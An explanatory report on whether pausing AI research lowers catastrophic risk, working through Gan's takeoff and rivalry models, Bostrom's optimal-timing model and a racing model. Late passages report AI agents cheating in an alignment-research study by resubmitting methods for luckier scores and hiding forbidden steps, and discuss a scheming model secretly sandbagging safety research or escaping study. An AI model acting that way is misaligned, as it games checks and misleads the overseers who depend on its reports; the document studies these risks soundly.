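Algorithmic improvements can accumulate during a pause, as chips can. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* argues this with a deliberately simple model, in which a pause mainly on software research can make the eventual takeoff faster. annawang's waiting rule allows training to continue partly for a similar reason: researchers would keep finding better algorithms during a training ban and could apply them all at once afterwards. Anthropic will also apply accumulated improvements, on a small scale, when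 it begins its delayed run.

An overhang can also cancel the benefit of a pause that comes too soon. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that a pause that begins and ends before the most critical period may leave people with no more time during that period, and possibly less. Because nobody knows exactly when that period will begin, felipecalerof recommends adjustable brakes, such as a cap that rises at a controlled rate or a tax with a variable rate. On this view, a pause of a few weeks now would do little harm, but it might not give people more time during the most critical part of takeoff.

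### How uncertain the figures are

The delay figures are rough. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, and the project describes many of their values as intuitive guesses. According to METR, changing only the parameter that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder can move the forecast for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo called the model the best available of its kind in 2025, but trusted it less to predict how fast takeoff would go than when it would begin. That is a serious limitation here because the benefit of a waiting period depends heavily on how fast AI improves while the rule is in force.

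Events in 2026 exposed a large error in the model. Even its most aggressive forecasts had implied that the recent speed-up at Anthropic was very unlikely. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new evidence, and in those runs the median date for full automation of AI research was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and adding evidence about the speed-up in May also moved the model's forecast later. They looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusions.

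If AI research is fully automated in February, a waiting period that starts in January would have only weeks to work before then. It could still slow the later stages, but the two-month delay to full automation would look optimistic. If the later dates are right, its effects would have more time to compound.

METR doubts that forecasting models can be tested here in the usual way, by checking whether they could have predicted the past, because AI did very little of the work of AI research before 2025. It suggests measuring the parameters directly, for example with randomised trials of how much AI speeds up researchers, repeated as AI models improve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gathers related data from inside the company, including how much its staff use AI agents, how researchers spend their time and how many experiments they run. These figures can show whether activity is increasing,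 but more code and more experiments do not necessarily mean proportionally more progress.

METR suggests that researchers give older models the tasks for which people now use newer ones and see how much worse they do. This would be particularly useful for judging waiting periods, because the table's figures for them depend on this gap. Anthropic's 14-day experiment gives the company a chance to measure the gap each time a new model is waiting for approval.

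## How months of safety research could lower the risk

A company that delays dangerous AI by a month still has to use that month well. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimated what the company might gain by modeling a single frontier company through takeoff. Most of the model's key inputs are judgments from the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent risk, so the results show what those judgments imply but cannot confirm them.

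### Computing power, knowledge and danger

At full speed, the company uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Gan chose this split, and real companies may use a smaller share for customers. Gan notes in a companion paper that, according to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. In the model, total computing power doubles every six months whatever the company does.

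Capability, F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder milestone to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. It grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the company's total computing power, and x is the share that goes to capability research. Gan sets ε at 0.5, so four times as much computing power only doubles the pace of research. The factor φ(F) represents the help that AI gives its own developers, and it rises tenfold during takeoff. Because K also grows, research is 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The company covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, and three quarters of the danger of going at full speed falls in those months.

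Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which starts at zero:

dS/dt = σ × y(s)

Here σ is the knowledge that a month of research yields when safety research gets its usual 5 percent of computing power, and y(s) adjusts that yield for a different share, s. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, since researchers can learn a good deal from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share. Giving safety research all of the computing power, or 20 times the usual amount, therefore makes it only 2.74 times as fast.

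Capability and knowledge together set the hazard rate:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state risk per month at capability F, and k(F) is the step risk per unit of capability gained, so monthly step risk depends on how fast capability is rising. The factor e^(−S) represents the protection that knowledge provides. Each increase of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) in S halves the hazard. In the basic model, knowledge never goes out of date, so a discovery in the first month still protects people from the last AI system.

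### What slowing down does by itself

Suppose that safety researchers learn nothing, so that S stays at zero. Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff then gives

H = ∫ h(F) dt + ∫ k(F) dF

Extra months increase only the first term, state risk. The second term, k(F) × dF/dt, adds the same risk for a given change in F at any speed, because multiplying it by a short time dt leaves k(F) dF.

In a simple example, AI development passes through five levels of capability, with a hazard of 0.02 for each month spent at a level and 0.1 for each advance. Spending one month at each level gives a cumulative hazard of 0.6, or a 45 percent risk of catastrophe. Spending two months at each level raises the hazard to 0.7 and the risk to 50 percent. To break even, the extra five months of safety research would have to remove a seventh of that total hazard.

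Gan finds the same pattern in the full scenario. Reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research leaves 7.7 percent for capability research and lengthens takeoff from 18 to 30 months. If safety research is useless, this raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes researchers use 21-month-old models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the time it adds comes late in takeoff, when models are most dangerous.

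A pause can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything during it. Computing power keeps growing while the company waits, so after a year's pause at the start of takeoff the company resumes with four times as much. It then moves through the dangerous later levels faster and spends less time exposed to each. In Gan's scenario this lowers the risk by about 5 points, though a year-long pause that begins after month 12.8 raises it. This benefit deserves little weight because it depends on a fast advance being no more dangerous than a slow one, and people who worry about compute overhang think a fast advance is more dangerous.

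Some economists use state risk to argue against any slowdown. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that standing still is not safe once a risky technology exists, and find that the pace of progress that minimises total risk may easily be high. But in an earlier version of their paper, they make clear that the argument is about speeding up all sectors together, including those that develop protection. It applies much less to a company that slows capability research while its safety researchers carry on, because that changes the balance between the two.

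Gan counts only the danger from AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also counts dangers that build up while the world waits for superintelligence, such as asteroid strikes and other technologies. These other dangers could matter over a delay of years, but they are unlikely to change the answer over a few weeks or months.

### Pauses of days, months and a year

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, begins its case for restraint with the observation that safety progress takes time. To estimate how much that time lowers the risk, Gan needed a value for σ, the rate at which safety research reduces later hazard. With no measurements to use, Gan derived it from the AI Futures Project's estimate that regulation could cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan modeled that regulation as a 12-month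 pause at the start of takeoff, during which computing power stays constant and safety research keeps its usual share. The pause cuts the risk to 40 percent if σ is about 0.086 a month, which means that each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

For a pause of d months, the cumulative hazard is

H(d) = 0.00235 × (1 − e^(−σd)) / σ + 1.386 × e^(−σd)

The cumulative hazard at full speed is 1.386, and it shrinks as knowledge accumulates. The term with 0.00235 is the state risk of waiting, which is small because the company pauses while its models are still fairly weak. After 12 months, knowledge has reduced the 1.386 to 0.493 and waiting has added 0.018. The total hazard of 0.511 corresponds to a 40 percent risk.

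The same formula gives the risk for shorter pauses and for less productive research. Apart from the fitted 12-month case, the figures in the table are illustrative calculations, not forecasts. All of them use a full-speed risk of 75 percent.

| Length of pause | Safety productivity | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 75% |
| 2.5 days | As fitted | 74.8% |
| 1 month | As fitted | 72.0% |
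| 3 months | As fitted | 65.9% |
| 6 months | As fitted | 56.7% |
| 12 months | As fitted | 40.0% |
| 12 months | Half as high | 57.2% |
| 12 months | Zero | 75.7% |

Lifland's middle estimate is that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by 2.5 days. A pause of that length lowers the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. That is a tiny share of the danger, but still a large benefit for a few days' work if the catastrophe is human extinction. The reduction could be larger in Anthropic's case, because if the company moves staff and computing power to safety for the full six weeks, its researchers will learn more than they would in 2.5 ordinary days.

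Each month of a year-long pause lowers the risk by about 2.5 to 3.1 percentage points, so in this model a modest pause has a modest effect, and no pause is too short to help. This is because the factor e^(−S) makes every bit of knowledge reduce the danger a little, so the model leaves out safety work that is worthless until it is finished.

The same pauses reduce the risk by fewer percentage points when the starting risk is lower. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and research removed the same fraction of the hazard, a month's pause would lower the risk to about 9.2 percent and a year's pause to about 3.8 percent.

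If safety research doesn't work, a year of it raises the risk by only 0.7 points (bottom row of the table), whereas a year at the fitted productivity lowers the risk by 35 points. If those were the only two possibilities, an early pause would reduce the expected risk as long as the chance that research works was above about 2 percent. This calculation leaves out rivals and what customers would lose, which are the main reasons not to pause.

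The company can also learn faster without slowing down. If it doubled safety's share of computing power from 5 to 10 percent and took the difference from customers, safety research would go about 21 percent faster. By Gan's formulas, the risk would then fall from 75 to about 65 percent, roughly as much as from a three-month pause. In a companion paper, Gan tests a larger transfer, concentrated early in takeoff, in which customers lose about two months of service. This lowers the risk to 51 percent, and every new capability still arrives on its original date. If this is right, moderate preparation lowers the risk far more than a delay of a few days. But the result depends heavily on how much safety researchers benefit from extra computing power, and Gan chose that figure for illustration.

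### What a regulator could promise

Gan shows that a regulator needs some assurance about safety productivity before it can promise both the public that the danger will never exceed some monthly limit and the industry that the limit will not delay AI by more than a year.

In the scenario, the cap on the hazard rate is 0.0492 per month, or about 1.6 percent per month for each of three companies. At full speed, the hazard rate passes this cap in month 13 and reaches 1.20 per month by the end of takeoff. Delay is limited to 12 months at every level of capability, because a rival could overtake the company at any of them, so takeoff may last at most 30 months.

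The final model determines how much the company has to learn. Without any safety knowledge, its state risk alone would be 2.82 a month, enough for a nearly 50 percent chance of catastrophe within a week. This is about 57 times the cap. Knowledge has to shrink the hazard by at least that factor before the model exists, so the required stock is

S ≥ ln(2.82 / 0.0492) ≈ 4.05

This amounts to about 5.8 halvings. With all computing power in safety research, the company gains 0.236 of knowledge a month at the fitted productivity, and each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole stock takes at least

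4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

No schedule can avoid this minimum, because the company has to produce the knowledge at some point and cannot produce it any faster. If research is less productive, the minimum rises in proportion. It reaches the permitted 30 months when productivity is 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the fitted value. Below that level, every rule breaks one of the two promises.

For example, at half the fitted productivity, the company would need at least 34.4 months. The regulator could allow a delay of at least 16.4 months instead of 12, or keep the deadline and raise the cap to at least 0.08 a month. Neither change is enormous, but the regulator has to set the rule before learning how productive the research is. Anyone who cannot rule out half the fitted productivity therefore cannot honestly promise both the 12-month limit and the original cap.

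The actual requirement is higher than 0.57, because a company that devoted all its resources to safety for 30 months would never develop the final model. Capping the monthly hazard also doesn't guarantee a lower total risk. If the hazard stayed at the cap for 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed.

### Learn, then replay

Gan's main way of keeping both promises is for the company to put all its computing power into safety research for 12 months while keeping capability at the Automated Coder level. The company then follows the original 18-month path, a year late.

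By then the company has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original research with an eighth of that power instead of half. The other seven eighths go to safety research until takeoff ends. Under this plan, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether a workable rule exists.

At a productivity of 0.69, the total risk is 8 percent, compared with the scenario's 75 percent at full speed. At the fitted productivity, it is 2 percent. These two risks are far below the 77 percent maximum under the cap, because the hazard stays well below the cap for most of the period and reaches it only at the very end.

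Customers would get no service for 30 months. Gan estimates that they would lose all of the value of the first two years' service but only 13 percent of the value over five years. The five-year loss is small because the value of the service grows so quickly that most of it comes after takeoff. That later value would not help a company pay its bills during the 30 months. Computing power also grows 32-fold over that period in the model, although much of the money for new chips would normally come from customers or from investors who expect the company to have customers.

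Better evidence about productivity would greatly reduce what customers lose under the plan. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, the company could learn for 7.5 months and then give 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value they would get over five years, but still about half of the value from the first two years. The risk at the fitted productivity would be 8 percent, because this version of the plan has no safety margin. Even this version would be much larger than anything companies have done so far.

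### If the assumptions are wrong

The most doubtful number is the 8.3 percent of later hazard that a month of research is assumed to remove. The AI Futures Project's 40 percent also reflects measures other than research, such as withdrawing misaligned models, but Gan credits the entire improvement to a year of research. If those other measures accounted for half of the fall in cumulative hazard, a month of research would remove only about 3.3 percent of later hazard. A one-month pause would then lower the risk from 75 percent to about 73.9 percent instead of 72 percent. Productivity would be about 0.4 of the fitted value, too low for the regulator to keep both promises.

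Some rules still work fairly well when safety research is less productive. Minimum compute shares, set to cause a year's delay, lower the risk by 59 percentage points at the fitted productivity, 35 points at half of it and 15 at a quarter. A hazard cap does worse because the company has to keep slowing down until it has learned enough. At half the fitted productivity, the company falls 25 months behind. If the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, the cap then raises the risk by 6.6 points, because the company spends so long with models that are already dangerous. In another version, Gan keeps each model's underlying danger fixed, so weaker research raises the full-speed risk to 94 percent. The cap then lowers the risk to 88 percent but delays the company by nearly 33 months.

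Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from today's models will protect people from much stronger ones. That assumption could fail if faults are better hidden in new models or if developers change their training methods. Lifland doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research. In Gan's scenario, a year-long pause that also moves capability researchers' computing power to safety cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent if all the knowledge carries over. If half of it is lost during takeoff, the risk falls only to about 31 percent. Learn-then-replay then needs a productivity of 1.07, so it would fail even at the fitted value. If none carried over, a pause with no growth in computing power would leave the risk slightly above 75 percent.

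Safety research can also speed up capability research, and the AI Futures Project thinks regulators will find it very hard to tell the two apart. If a fifth of the computing power used for safety research effectively advances capabilities, a year's pause with extra safety research lowers the risk by 49 points instead of 55. The hazard cap then raises the risk by 24 points instead of lowering it by about 10, because the company responds to the cap by moving computing power into safety research.

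The basic model stops counting danger when takeoff ends. This would be reasonable if top-expert-dominating AI that was still under control could help align its successors. Gan also models a case where the final model remains dangerous after takeoff, but the danger gradually fades as safety research continues. In this case, the benefit of an early pause hardly changes, but making researchers use older models lowers the risk by 30 points instead of 7, because knowledge gained late in takeoff continues to protect people long afterwards.

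Gan holds the total at 75 percent in that version too, so it shows how the best policy changes but not how much worse the outlook would be. If danger after takeoff were added to the 75 percent and never faded, it could become very large. A constant hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a 70 percent risk over ten years. The knowledge from a year-long pause at the fitted productivity would lower that to about 35 percent if it still applied, leaving a large risk for later research to reduce.

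## When a month of preparation is worth most

Safety researchers can probably learn more from studying a dangerous system itself than from studying its weaker predecessors. If so, a month of preparation is worth more late in development than early. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, includes this idea in a model of when to launch superintelligence. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best course is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

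The model considers only people now alive and how long they can expect to live. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will eventually die without it. He gives the average person 40 more years. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has probability x of killing everyone, launching at once lengthens the average life whenever

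(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Life expectancy would rise at any risk below about 97 percent. Bostrom told a critic that he was only pointing this out, not calling such a risk acceptable.

### Why the best delay is often short

People can also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk. Let P be the risk at launch and k the rate at which research reduces it. Waiting a little longer lengthens the average life as long as

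kP > m₀(1 − P) − m₁

The left side is the risk that research removes. On the right, m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before a launch (1/40), so m₀(1 − P) is the loss from people who die waiting but would have survived the launch. The much smaller m₁ (1/1,400) accounts for people also being alive while they wait.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, so that k is about 0.105. Waiting stops being worthwhile after about eight months, when the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent. The table gives Bostrom's best delays for other cases.

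| Yearly cut in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

At a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delay is longest when research makes moderate progress. If research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, waiting a year causes more deaths than it prevents. If it cuts the risk by 99 percent a year, nearly all the benefit of waiting comes in the first year.

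Gan's fitted productivity implies that safety research cuts risk by roughly 64 percent a year. At that rate, the best delay would be about two to four years for starting risks between 20 and 75 percent. So even in a model that counts the losses from every month of delay, the best delay can be much longer than anything companies have tried, provided safety research is that productive.

### A burst of progress once the system exists

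Bostrom then lets the speed of research vary. Before the dangerous system exists, researchers must work with precursors and theories that may not apply to it, and he assumes they cut the risk by 5 or 10 percent a year. Once they have the system, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He assumes the risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 3.6 months and 25 percent for another year. After that the easy discoveries run out, and progress slows to 5 or 10 percent a year for five years and 2 percent a year from then on.

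At these rates, a 20 percent risk would fall to about 14 percent in the first 3.6 months and to 10.5 percent after the following year. Five more years at 5 percent a year would lower it only to about 8 percent. Before the system existed, researchers would have needed seven years to reduce the risk as much as they do in those first 3.6 months.

The best pause is therefore short and late. In one version of Bostrom's model, five years of slow progress come before the system exists. The best pause after those five years is 9 months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50 percent. If the decision-maker can also shorten the early stage, the best choice for both starting risks is to skip all five years and pause for 1.3 years at the end. Keeping the early years as well is worth it only at much higher risks, such as 80 percent. This version assumes that people discount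 the future and that an extra year of life is worth less when the life is already long.

The case for a late pause depends on these rates, which Bostrom assumes. It also depends on the finished system being fairly harmless until launch, but a system that can escape or sabotage research is dangerous while people are studying it. In the 20 percent example, a monthly chance of catastrophe of about 2 percent during the pause would cancel the benefit of the first 3.6 months. Bostrom tests a more dangerous world by doubling the ordinary death rate, which shortens one of his pauses from 1.3 years to 6.6 months, but this adds only about 0.2 percent to the monthly risk of death.

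Gan's scenario includes the danger during development, and in it a year-long pause that starts late in takeoff raises the risk. The two models differ mainly on whether people can safely keep a very capable system while they study it. Good security and strict isolation would make a late pause more useful, and companies have to build both in advance.

### Letting test results decide

In practice nobody will know exactly how dangerous the finished system is. Bostrom models this uncertainty with a decision-maker who starts out believing that seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, are equally likely. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, the system takes a safety test. The decision-maker uses the result to revise these probabilities, then chooses whether to launch or keep working.

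Testing can lengthen or shorten the pause. In the version with five early years at 10 percent progress, it doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In a version with no early stage, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Bostrom counts both as improvements because people now alive gain from an earlier launch, but the second is worse for someone who only wants to avoid catastrophe.

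Still, unlike a fixed pause, a pause that responds to evidence can end early for a safe system and continue for a dangerous one. That is a reason to let regulators extend a waiting period of 60 to 90 days when tests go badly. Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### Counting future generations

The answer changes dramatically once future generations count. Bostrom cites a simple model from 2021 by Binder, in which the only goal is for humanity to survive. Let a be the chance that a launch goes well, a′ the speed at which safety research raises it, and δ the background risk, meaning the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first. Binder's rule is to wait as long as

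a′/a > δ

Suppose again that the risk from launching is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, waiting is clearly worthwhile, and it remains so until the launch risk falls to about 1 percent, when another year would raise the chance of success only from 99 to 99.1 percent. Reaching that level takes nearly 30 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model.

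Most of this difference comes from the background risk. Bostrom in effect uses an individual's chance of dying, about 2.5 percent a year, which is 25 times the 0.1 percent in the example. Nobody knows the right figure for humanity, and the recommended wait depends heavily on it. At 1 percent a year, the recommended wait under Binder's rule would be about eight years.

Even a little concern for later generations justifies a much longer delay and lowers the risk at launch. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the delays for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for those generations. The eight-month delay became 11 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 percent to 6 percent. Those people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

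Several critics think Bostrom's restriction makes the paper misleading. Jan Kulveit objected that people now alive care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and that many want their children to flourish and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the restricted view as a complete ethics, but considered it one part of a plausible ethics and worth examining separately. He also pointed out that people want their parents to live longer, which favours an earlier launch.

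Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said the assumption practically decides the answer. He argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. This seems true, but as Habryka said, caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

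In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown reckless conclusions and of ignoring consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. Kulveit had raised a similar worry, and Bostrom replied that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform whoever makes the decision. Bostrom expects the actual process to fall short of the ideal, so he thinks the useful question is how people might improve it a little.

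These objections are strong reasons not to take Bostrom's short delays as policy advice, but they weaken the argument about when to pause less. If research speeds up once the dangerous system exists, someone who cares about future generations should also want a pause at that stage, but a longer one.

### When slower progress prolongs the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to move quickly that does count future generations. Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. If technology advances at speed v, crossing a small range dA takes dA/v years, so the cumulative hazard is

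H = ∫ [δ(A) / v(A)] dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A. Halving the speed doubles the time spent at each level and so doubles the cumulative hazard. For example, a stretch that takes ten years at a hazard rate of 2 percent a year carries an 18 percent risk. At half speed, it carries a 33 percent risk.

A permanent standstill is the worst option in this model, because any constant yearly risk eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. They also argue that richer societies will sacrifice more for safety, so the risk may rise and then fall as technology advances. In that case, faster growth would bring the safer period sooner.

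The argument is weaker when protection improves over time regardless of how fast technology advances. In one of the paper's examples, protection improves this way while technology makes the world more dangerous. Humanity then has some chance of surviving indefinitely if technology grows with the square root of time, but catastrophe is certain if technology grows faster than linearly.

Which case fits AI depends partly on who does the safety research. Human researchers need months to run experiments and understand the results, however fast capabilities advance, so a slower advance lets them learn more at each capability level. If AI systems do most of the research, protection depends much more on how capable those systems are, and slowing capability research also slows safety research. The benefit of delay then depends on whether companies keep using their existing systems for safety research.

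### A year or two, or many years

Amodei saw little use for a pause in 2023, but he wants to slow down now because people can learn much about alignment from today's models, which they couldn't from earlier ones. He believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers use it to advance alignment. Society would also have more time to debate how people should use the technology.

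This applies a version of Bostrom's argument to the present, when models already provide some of the burst. The argument is less convincing for other kinds of preparation. Even without a model capable of deceiving anyone, governments could have used extra time in 2023 to train inspectors, and companies could have used it to improve their security. Some of that work takes years, so starting it late does harm even if alignment research benefits from waiting.

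In November, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland disagrees about how long this would take. He thinks it requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, and therefore probably requires an international agreement.

Somebody can agree with Lifland that a year or two is not enough and still think those years are worth a great deal. In Gan's model, with research productivity at its fitted value and a 75 percent risk at full speed, a one-year pause lowers the risk to 40 percent and a two-year pause lowers it to about 18 percent. Amodei could fairly call that a great reduction, but few people would call 18 percent very small. A four-year pause would lower the risk to about 5 percent, or to only about 18 percent if research were half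 as productive.

### How productive is safety research?

The best recent evidence that safety research can be done quickly comes from AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to fix ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and a tendency to exploit flawed measures of success. The target model for each fault was small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the largest models have hundreds of billions or more.

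Five agents worked in parallel on a fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the target model on one chip and posted the results for the others to build on. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve every one of them to score anything. A separate program scored the methods, kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents and disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

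The agents reduced all ten faults, and in every case their highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The agents found a better method for all seven faults on which the researchers submitted ideas, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, whereas the researchers received $150.

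The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, who could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. The agents sometimes cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score or by hiding a forbidden step. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

Even with these caveats, the experiment is good evidence that AI can greatly speed up work on faults people already know how to measure. Somebody still has to build the measurements, and training against one benchmark did not produce a fix that generalised. If agents can handle the measurable faults in days, most of a pause would go to problems that nobody can yet score reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research on such problems could contain serious errors that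 neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A company would then launch a dangerous system believing it was safe.

AI agents also fall well short of people in research taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that researchers published in 2026. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. The agents were better at finding the right topics than at turning them into promising approaches. People may remain the bottleneck in developing such approaches, so a few extra months of their time could be worth more than one would expect from the agents' speed.

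More worryingly, a model might do safety research badly on purpose. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists sabotage by a scheming model as a separate way for automated research to fail. If a model secretly did only two thirds of the work it could, a company would need 15 months to do ten months' work, and might not know it was behind. Bostrom's burst of progress relies partly on the new system's help, so it would be smaller if the system held back. This is a reason to check automated safety research before takeoff, while people can still understand most of it.

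### How a bad pause can raise the risk

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Badly written rules could lead companies to do paperwork instead of reducing danger. An exemption for national security could move the most advanced work into military programmes, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent alignment research. A government might build a surveillance system to enforce the pause and keep it afterwards. The pause could also become permanent by default, which Bostrom would consider a disaster in itself because people would lose the benefits of superintelligence.

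Some of the harms can happen even if no pause takes place. If campaigners predict a catastrophe that does not arrive, people may ignore the next warning. AI companies might respond to the campaign by playing down the risks and sidelining their own safety researchers. Bostrom concedes that a failed campaign could also do some good, for example by attracting money to safety research.

One reader objected that much of this list describes failing to pause rather than pausing. That is fair, though a policy that often fails in harmful ways is still risky. More seriously, Bostrom gives no probabilities, so we can't tell from the list whether the average pause helps or hurts. The list is more useful for comparing kinds of pause. He finds a front-runner's voluntary pause relatively attractive, because it needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government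 moratorium could last longer but risks more of the listed harms, and a strict international ban is the most likely to become permanent.

A pause can also come too early. People may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more. Suppose the public and investors will accept only one pause of 3.6 months. At Bostrom's rates, using it before the dangerous system exists would lower a 20 percent risk to 19.7 percent, while using it just after would lower the risk to 13.9 percent. A short pause now is much easier to defend if it helps with the next one, for example by giving companies practice at stopping and regulators practice at checking that they have stopped.

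## How rivals change the effect of restraint

A developer that slows down reaches each dangerous stage later, with more safety research behind it. Its rivals may not slow down, and if a less careful one catches up, it will build the same dangerous AI with less preparation. One developer's restraint therefore lowers the world's risk only if rivals stay behind, slow down too or become more careful.

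### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem with a few variables. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

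Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity lowers the five-team risk to 60 percent and removes the two-team risk entirely.

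Information makes the race more dangerous. The risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two teams know their own capabilities, whether or not they also know each other's. A leader that sees a rival close behind has little room for precautions. Requiring companies to reveal their capabilities could therefore backfire, although openness may also reduce enmity by building trust.

The same formulas suggest that competition does not necessarily cancel out one team's restraint. Suppose the two teams start at 50 percent risk, and one raises its safety level to 0.6. If the other does not react, the careful team wins only about 40 percent of the time, and the overall risk falls to 46 percent. It would have fallen to 40 percent if both teams had raised their safety to 0.6. But the other team's best response is to raise its own safety level to about 0.56, because it no longer has to sacrifice as much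 safety to keep up. The overall risk is then 42 percent, and the careful team's chance of winning without a disaster rises from 25 to 28 percent. This is a toy model, and the result requires the rival to see the extra care and believe in it.

### A leader and a follower six months behind

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country to the 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent risk. The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's algorithms and methods. If a is the monthly progress from its own research and G is the gap in capability, the follower's total monthly progress is

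a + δG

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Gan's fitted value is 10.6 percent, which means that diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first.

If the leader halts, diffusion weakens as the gap narrows, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by itself. With a held constant, it catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

When diffusion supplies about four fifths of the follower's initial progress, the leader can pause for about twice its original lead before the follower draws level. A leader that is six months ahead, for example, can pause for about 12 months.

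The table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. Both countries continue safety research during a pause, though the follower learns only half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

| Policy | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 87% |
| The leader alone pauses for about 12 months | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | – |
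| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 26% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10% |

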